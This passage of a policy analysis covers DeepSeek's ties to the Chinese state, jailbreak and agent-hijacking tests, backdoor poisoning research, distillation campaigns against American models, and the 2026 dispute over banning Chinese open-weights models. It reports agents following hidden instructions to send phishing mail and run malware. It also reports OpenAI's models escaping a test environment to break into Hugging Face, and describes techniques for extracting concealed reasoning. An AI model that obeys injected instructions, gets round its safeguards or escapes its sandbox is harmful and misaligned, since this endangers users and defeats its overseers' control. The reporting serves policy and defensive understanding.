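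State investors supplied about 19% of the money across both rounds. Their share of the company is smaller if the new investors together own only part of it. WireScreen (2026), which traces the ownership of Chinese companies, appears to put Liang's control of DeepSeek at 81.6% as of August, before the second round.

State money can be missing from a company's shareholder list, though. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appeared on its direct share register. A minority investor can also have influence. The Wire China argued that the national AI fund's stake could help the state steer DeepSeek's products towards its aims, such as relying less on foreign chips.

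There is some evidence of such steering and of its limits. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If DeepSeek felt obliged to try, the request was a form of influence, though well short of day-to-day control.

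The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models is limited evidence that the state controls the company, because anyone can download them. The military needs no help from DeepSeek to run them, just as Airbnb did not need Alibaba's help to run Qwen. The November 2026 House report found that the military uses DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Procurement records cited in the report indicate that the military also sought servers able to run these models for a command system, and it has explored running Chinese models on isolated internal networks. The same report found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a different company. Those visits would be more worrying if they led to joint work, but nobody has disclosed what was discussed.

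OpenAI was right that the state could pressure DeepSeek, but it had no public evidence for calling the company "state-controlled." The word "subsidised" fits DeepSeek better now than when OpenAI used it.

### Will DeepSeek's models help criminals?

The Cisco test that OpenAI linked to used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 of them on R1, and it blocked none, according to Fortune (2025). Fifty prompts is a small sample, but if R1 could block at least 6% of such prompts, the chance of it blocking none of the 50 would be less than 5%.

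OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26% of the prompts. This comparison supports OpenAI's claim, but the Cisco researchers also tested other American models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which millions of people were using through ChatGPT, failed 86% of the time, and Meta's open-weights Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time. DeepSeek did worst, but only somewhat worse than GPT-4o.

OpenAI also said the result reflected how the CCP views American intellectual property, but nothing in the test supports that. Llama's failures can't reflect the CCP's views, and a simpler explanation for both models is that their developers put less work into safeguards.

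CAISI ran a larger test later that year. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that R1-0528, which it describes as DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

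CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hide instructions in a document an agent will read, to try to make the agent follow them instead of the user's instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

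The difference is too large to put down to chance or to one badly chosen prompt, but several features of CAISI's test limit what it says about OpenAI's claims:

- TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran model weights on its own machines instead of using vendors' services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't available to download. The results say little about DeepSeek's hosted service, which may have extra filters, and nothing about what happens to users' data.
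- R1-0528 was about ten weeks older than GPT-5. American models had become much harder to jailbreak since GPT-4o.
- CAISI compared one Chinese developer with two American ones known for their work on safeguards. With no other Chinese developer and no Llama, the comparison can't show whether the weakness comes from China or from DeepSeek.
- CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted."

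Weak safeguards that let almost anyone direct a model are also a different problem from secret control by Beijing, and they are dangerous whoever owns the developer. For a business, the hijacking result matters most because it concerns attacks on honest users.

Strong safeguards wouldn't have prevented criminal use, either. The November 2026 House report describes a test in which researchers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weights model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny. A criminal with that much to spend could do the same to a model released with strong safeguards.

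### Looking for hidden manipulation

The claim that China could make DeepSeek's models harm their users is the most serious one for people who run downloaded weights, and the hardest to test. One way to test it is to check whether a model writes worse code for people the Chinese government dislikes.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. It found serious flaws in about 19% of the code when the prompt contained nothing political, and in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) took the study as a sign that the flaws might be intentional.

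CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. Training a model to avoid certain subjects can have side effects on unrelated work, so R1 may have learned to associate Tibet with bad behaviour in general. The flaws are a problem for the control system's owner whatever caused them, but the cause matters a great deal for OpenAI's claim, which was about an order from the party.

A larger study by the defence contractor Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese models repeatedly wrote insecure code, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. The flaws passed ordinary code review but showed up in security testing. That would be closer to what OpenAI feared, but the evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests. The design allowed 10,800 combinations of five models, eight coding tasks, 27 trigger conditions, two languages and five kinds of user. The researchers ran 3,389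 tests, some of them repeats, so most combinations went untested. They could score only 1,016 of those tests because the models refused so many requests. The study also compared the four Chinese models with only one other model. Booz Allen sells security services to the US government, so it has its own interest in such findings.

The House report's section on growing risks relies on research of this kind, and adds that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That warning is correct but hard to act on, because ordinary evaluations may miss the same thing in any model. War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a back door in a model with 13 billion parameters. An outsider could therefore corrupt an American model without its developer noticing. DeepSeek differs in that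 its own government could order it to corrupt its model, and it would have full access to the training.

### The bans on government systems

Australia, Taiwan and Texas had all banned DeepSeek from government devices by early February 2025, before OpenAI wrote its submission. The April 2025 House report, published a month after the submission, suggested barring US federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. OpenAI's influence on that report is hard to judge because governments were already restricting DeepSeek.

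Federal restrictions took longer. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models in December 2025. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The November 2026 House report's recommendations for federal systems, contractors and critical infrastructure would go further by covering all Chinese-developed models, with a narrow process for exceptions.

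OpenAI did not repeat its request for a ban in its next submission to the same White House office, an October 2025 letter from its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). The letter didn't mention DeepSeek or propose restricting any model. Most of it is about electricity, including a proposal to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year to keep up with China. OpenAI also asked that CAISI regularly compare foreign models with others and that the government publish advice on them for its own buyers and for operators of critical infrastructure.

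OpenAI didn't explain why it left out the request, and the omission doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had withdrawn it. The diffusion rule, to which OpenAI had attached the ban, was no longer being enforced by then. Still, if OpenAI had regarded Chinese models in friendly countries' data centres as an urgent danger, the letter's chapter on national security would have been an obvious place to mention it.

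### How well the remedy fits the danger

The claim about user data justifies keeping sensitive information away from DeepSeek's hosted service. Banning the service on government devices does this directly and with little disruption, because officials can use other models. Companies that handle medical or defence records have the same reason to avoid it. The claim does not justify stopping a data centre in Japan from running the weights, because doing so sends no data to China.

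OpenAI listed its proposed ban among measures to protect American intellectual property, such as chip designs and model weights, in foreign data centres. Chinese networking equipment or a Chinese-owned operator might help someone steal these. A DeepSeek model could do so only if it ran as an agent with access to the right systems, and good security would deny that access to any customer's agent, whoever trained the model.

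The risk of manipulation does apply to weights, but its severity depends on how the model is used. A hidden flaw in code for a power station could be disastrous, while a flaw in a model that sorts restaurant reviews would hardly matter. OpenAI sensibly warned about critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, but its proposed ban was not limited to them. It would also have covered low-risk uses if the model met the vague test for privacy and security.

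A ban that only lawful users obey does even less to prevent crime. According to the House report, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from Korean data centres would not have protected the banks, because attackers can download the model's weights and run them anywhere.

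The ban would have helped American developers' sales. A country that wanted American chips would have had to keep some Chinese models out of its data centres, and many customers there would have needed a replacement. OpenAI hoped to bring many countries into the top tier, so the condition could have covered much of the world market. But OpenAI would have had to share the gain, because in March 2025 it had no recent open-weights model, and customers who wanted to run a model on their own machines would probably have turned to Meta or the French company Mistral.

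Narrower measures can deal with most of the danger. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI systems from the risks of their spread, which it thinks arise even if "no one in Beijing lifts a finger." That makes proof of state control less important than proof of what a model does. CNAS therefore wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of the release of an advanced Chinese model, and to set standards for how cloud companies test models from developers they don't trust.

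Three days is very little time to find a well-hidden back door, so an early assessment would mostly catch obvious problems such as weak safeguards. But a downloaded model doesn't change, so testers can keep examining it for as long as people use it. OpenAI's October 2025 request for regular comparisons and published advice is close to this kind of continued testing, and fits the danger better than the ban it had proposed seven months earlier.

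## The campaign against distillation of American models

OpenAI and Anthropic also want the government to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. They call this illicit and dangerous, but distillation is also a normal way to build a model, and American developers routinely use it on their own models. Any law would have to distinguish the distillation these companies object to from this ordinary use, which is difficult.

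### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model, the student, sends many tasks to a stronger one, the teacher, and saves the answers. The student then trains on those answers much as it would on any other text. For each word fragment the teacher wrote, the training program calculates

penalty = −ln p

where p is the probability that the student gave to that fragment. At p = 0.1 the penalty is 2.3, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.7. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring the penalty down. Over many answers, the student picks up the teacher's way of solving problems as well as its phrasing.

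Distillation saves compute mainly by sparing the student model failed attempts. If the student can solve a hard programming problem once in 50 tries, training by trial and error takes about 50 attempts to produce one success to learn from. A teacher model that solves the problem half the time needs about two attempts, which run on its developer's chips. A Chinese developer that distils an American model therefore gets some use out of chips it can't buy.

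DeepSeek measured the advantage of distillation in its 2025 paper on R1 by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition when trained through large-scale trial and error, and 72.6% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

The most valuable examples include the teacher's reasoning, which is the text a model writes before it answers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide this text and show users a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, and that the student trained on full reasoning generally did better too.

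Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. A developer using distillation still needs a capable base model, which takes trillions of words of text from other sources to train.

Toner also said that distillation is common. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics often train models on the outputs of commercial ones. Developers mostly tolerate this unless someone uses the result to compete with them.

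### The accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In the memo, which The News quotes, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically.

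Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

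In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the image recognition company SenseTime.

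| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
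| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count; ran its own resale service |
| SenseTime | none | no count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

DeepSeek, the company most often accused in Washington, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. Alibaba's total is more than five times the figure in the June letter, so at least 122 million of its exchanges must have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic later found earlier exchanges it had missed.

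The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much any developer learned. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and others used Claude to grade answers. Some of the exchanges came from customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of programming tools.

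If this is right, the companies deceived their own customers as well as Anthropic. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person to what appeared to be Kimi, and the records went to an American company. It also means some people who were impressed by Moonshot's hosted service may have been using Claude, though this problem doesn't affect tests on downloaded weights.

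OpenAI described another campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning that the company keeps hidden, without breaking its encryption. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July, which would have been too late to contribute much to Kimi K3, released on 16 July.

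### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this directly. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment methods, timing and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It published descriptions of this evidence and some of the prompts, but only Anthropic and those it shares data with can see the account records. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot in its September accusation.

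The accusations support one another. Mahmood told Congress that Google and xAI had also made them, and each company would have seen the activity in its own records. But all of these companies compete with the accused. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre and left OpenAI's board in 2023, thought there was strong evidence that Chinese developers were distilling American models.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese developers of distilling American companies' models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named StepFun and five of the seven developers that Anthropic accused. The agencies have investigative powers that the American companies lack, but they may also have relied on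 those companies' data.

Some details in the advisory are wrong or doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 had been Anthropic's flagship for only a few weeks when K3 came out, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

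DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June either, according to Euronext. The Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

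### What the companies want and what the government has done

According to RANE (2026), Anthropic suggested a law against "distillation attacks" in May 2026, and in its June letter it also asked for tighter chip controls and clearer antitrust rules that would let American developers share information about such attacks. 新智元 reports that OpenAI also called on Congress in November to legislate and to strengthen export controls.

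On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum by Kratsios, its science and technology director. As quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The Next Web described the memorandum, which did not itself impose penalties, as a commitment to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

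The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) reported that the bill had support from both parties. In June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect American models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

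In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities taken from American models. They added that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. They recommended that the government share threat information, help strengthen defences and penalise illicit extraction.

Meanwhile the companies improved their own defences. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, the company estimated that new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. 许 describes three of them:

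- **Control of the reasoning.** Distillers had been saving an encrypted reference to Claude's reasoning, then editing the conversation around it to make Claude write the reasoning out. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can no longer edit that history on the newest models.
- **Filters.** A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language.
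- **Cost.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. OpenAI says it bans thousands of accounts in a typical week and tens of thousands in some weeks.

Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The new controls also do nothing about transcripts that ordinary users produce and resellers sell. But even a reduction of 90% suggests that developers can do much to stop distillation without a new law.

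### Does distillation undo the chip controls?

The security argument for penalizing distillation starts with export controls on chips. Anthropic argued in February that distillation undermines these controls by giving Chinese developers another way to catch up. It added that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for the controls.

Both claims can be true, because training a student model still takes compute. But chip controls become less effective against distillation as it saves more compute.

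The main question is how much distillation helps Chinese developers, and the answers vary widely. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part." Kratsios wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, since they also have skilled researchers and other ways of getting American secrets, such as hacking and hiring. The agencies based their claim on the scale of the campaigns, but a company may send millions of requests because they are cheap, even if its model would succeed without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in Chinese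 AI as a whole.

The experiments by DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI show that a student model can gain a lot from a few hundred thousand good examples, so the numbers in the accusations are easily large enough to matter. The experiments don't show what Qwen or Kimi would have scored without Claude. Finding out would require training two versions of the same Chinese model, one with American outputs and one without, which only the developers could do.

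A rough estimate is possible from the size of the capability gap. With a seventh of the compute and equally good techniques, Chinese models should be about eight months behind, by the formula used earlier for chip controls. Most recent measurements put them four to eight months behind. If distillation explains the whole difference, it is worth up to four months, as much as having

20^(4/12) ≈ 2.7

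times as many chips. Rented chips and published research probably explain some of the difference too, which would make distillation's share smaller. Its share could also be larger. DeepSeek's founder thought Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as American ones for the same result, and distillation may be making up for that.

The new defences may provide better evidence of whether distillation is the core of Chinese development, as the agencies claim. If it is, and the defences work as well as Anthropic says, the Chinese models of 2027 should fall noticeably further behind. The test will be imperfect, because distillers can switch to less protected models and the November 2026 rule on rented chips will also slow Chinese developers. But if the gap stays the same despite the defences and the rule, the agencies' claim will be hard to maintain.

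### Does distillation strip out safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that a distilled model learns the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic reported that in its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges used to train it contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

Missing safeguards matter less when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can remove safeguards from a downloaded copy, as the House committees' test on Zhipu's model showed. A Chinese developer that never distilled Claude would also have to build its own safeguards. The stronger concern is that distillation gives everyone dangerous abilities sooner.

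According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, it turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises and tried to collect Claude Fable 5's solutions to them. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader. That September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weights model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this finding without naming the developer.

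This is a serious danger, and distillation probably contributed to it. Fable's safeguards worked, and Zhipu succeeded by finding a model with weaker ones, which suggests that stronger safeguards on other models would help. Being on the Entity List since January 2025 did not stop Zhipu. Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains. Adding more companies to the list would therefore do little unless the listing also blocked their access to American models.

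### Public enforcement of a private contract

A less favourable reading is that the companies want the government to enforce their terms of service. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated the campaigns as a breach of contract because the aim was to build competing models. A contract is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that used false names. Copyright offers little help, since American law protects only works by human authors. Trade secret law might apply if distillation let a developer recreate a rival's training data, but the question is unsettled.

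A law would therefore give American developers a valuable protection that they mostly lack now. Osmonbekov treated the dispute with Alibaba as a question about how well Anthropic could defend its lead before selling shares to the public. If rivals can reproduce much of a new model's ability within months for the price of its outputs, the developer has less time to earn back what it spent.

The companies also trained their own models on other people's work without asking, including enormous amounts of text collected from the internet. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that American developers must be free to train on copyrighted material. A novelist could reasonably ask why these companies may train on books without permission while other developers may not train on the companies' models' answers.

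The companies' best reply is that the distillers used fraud to get the models' answers. Anthropic describes stolen credit cards, stolen access keys and false identities, which harm other people and are already crimes. Fortune (2026) described a debate over where such fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. A law that concentrates on the fraud depends less on the claim that learning from a model's outputs is wrong in itself.

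### Whom would penalties catch?

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation, usually through fraud. OpenAI defines "adversarial distillation" more broadly, as "the systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. This definition does not require fraud, secrecy or large scale. If a law adopted it, an American start-up could be breaking the law by using answers it had paid for to improve a small competing model.

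The agencies' advisory shows how easily an official list could include legitimate work. It names gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used for distillation. OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and build on them. Moonshot did not need a false account to run it, and training on its outputs would not evade any access restriction.

Penalties on companies would also affect models that owe little to distillation. Alibaba makes dozens of Qwen models, and Anthropic says Claude's outputs went into versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Sanctions on Alibaba could affect earlier versions and the American businesses that run them. A penalty on particular models would be narrower but harder to apply, because distillation is only one part of training, and nobody can tell from a model's weights how much it contributed. Even a model that writes like Claude may have learned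 from text that Claude's users posted online. The government would need records of what a developer took and how the developer used it, and for now many of those records would come from the developer's competitors.

Some of the proposed defences could also harm honest customers. The agencies advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why, which could be dangerous in medical or security work. Blocking a request openly, as Anthropic does, at least lets the customer complain. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests, but a business that sends a million a day could still lose hundreds and would have to pay for them.

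IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argued that the government needed to follow the White House memorandum with chip policy and specific ways to hold offenders accountable. Toner warned against measures that target distillation alone, because they could make American products harder to use or draw attention away from hacking and spies inside the companies. She preferred to have the FBI and intelligence agencies investigate whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns and whether the Chinese government helps them.

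Toner did support the companies on antitrust. Their lawyers have advised them to limit what they tell each other about attacks, and she wanted the Justice Department to clarify that they may cooperate on defence. Such cooperation would address the problem well, since Zhipu went from one American company to another until it found an easier target. But an agreement among leading sellers about whom to refuse is also a classic way to exclude a rival. The department's guidance could let the companies share technical signs of an attack, such as account patterns and prompts, while leaving each to decide separately whom it serves and at what price.

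## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weights models

In July 2026, some US officials considered barring American companies from using Chinese models at all, a more direct step than penalizing the models' makers for distillation. Anthropic then denied ever wanting such a ban, and OpenAI signed a letter against restricting open-weights models. Critics replied that the measures Anthropic did support would have much the same effect.

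### How the dispute unfolded

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and its ability and low price revived an old argument inside the Trump administration. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a ban was gaining support again. According to its unnamed sources, officials had considered four ways of restricting Chinese models in 2025:

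- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
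- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weights models, under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some important opponents had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials more worried about national security had become more vocal.

One of Axios' sources close to the administration also said that leading AI developers or their allies brought it an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The day before the article appeared, David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside the government, wrote that the "leading closed labs" wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition."

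Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weights models. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* report, the two companies had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

None of this shows that either company asked for a ban in 2026. Axios' source did not name the developers and also mentioned their "allies," and a company can warn about a risk without wanting the product banned. The restrictions in the *Times* report could be the chip controls and distillation penalties that both companies openly request. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, though he was speaking only for himself. Still, in March 2025 OpenAI had proposed banning some Chinese models from data centres in friendly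 countries, so the suspicion had some basis.

The first organised opposition came from customers. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. According to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026), the association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which it warned would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

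The forecast of "hundreds" comes from companies that would have to pay more. Some start-ups would struggle to replace a Chinese model, particularly those that have built their main product on one. For others the change might be easy. DoorDash told House investigators that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one would take six months, IANS reported. But DoorDash has more engineers and money than a new company.

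### The industry letter

Two days after the start-ups wrote, 25 organisations published Nvidia's three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X.

The signatories argued that open weights let businesses use cheap models for simple jobs, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that others can modify a model in ways that are hard to trace. But they thought defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure." They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to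 compute and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models."

These companies had commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft rents out computers that customers use to run open-weights models. According to The Decoder's summary, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their market position, and planned their response in private messages and calls. The letter was therefore part of a lobbying campaign, as were the warnings about open weights.

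None of the first signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend. The list had grown to 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The August version on Microsoft's website includes Amazon but still not Anthropic.

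OpenAI gave up little by signing. The letter never mentions China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so a company could sign it and still support restrictions on Chinese models. Signatories also accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, which suits OpenAI's campaign against distillation. But readers knew which proposal had prompted the letter, so OpenAI would now find it awkward to call for a general ban.

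### What Amodei said Anthropic wanted

On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic published a post in which Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He also argued that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of the dangers that worried him most.

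He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the US had and use them to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public or whether an American company uses them. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

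His second worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. He thought open weights from any country could make this worse, because developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them. But the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition," but said this had never been his goal.

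Amodei's argument holds for both dangers. A ban would not even cost Chinese developers much money, since companies like Airbnb and DoorDash pay them nothing. But he left out the danger that a ban would address best, which is that a hidden flaw in a Chinese model might harm the American company running it. A ban would protect legitimate businesses from that harm by keeping them from using the model. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is thin, but someone who takes OpenAI's 2025 warning about it seriously has a reason to support a ban.

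Amodei supported three other measures:

1. **Chips.** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways round the controls.
2. **Distillation.** The government should deter industrial-scale copying, which he said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.
3. **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

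He agreed with much of the industry letter but doubted that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where an attacker with a model's help might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

A cybersecurity incident that month supports the signatories' letter on cyber defence, but it isn't evidence about viruses. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open-weights models on its own machines. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concluded that the defenders had less access to capable tools than the attacker did, and recommended giving accountable professionals fewer restrictions. That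 would help defenders without publishing anything.

### Would the three measures disable open models anyway?

Two days after Amodei's post, Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt (2026) that Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted to ban the conditions that make good open-weights models possible. Sacks called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture," meaning the use of regulation to protect the companies it covers. Fortune (2026) reported that he also complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that license drivers in the US. Whether these criticisms are right depends on which policy measure is being judged.

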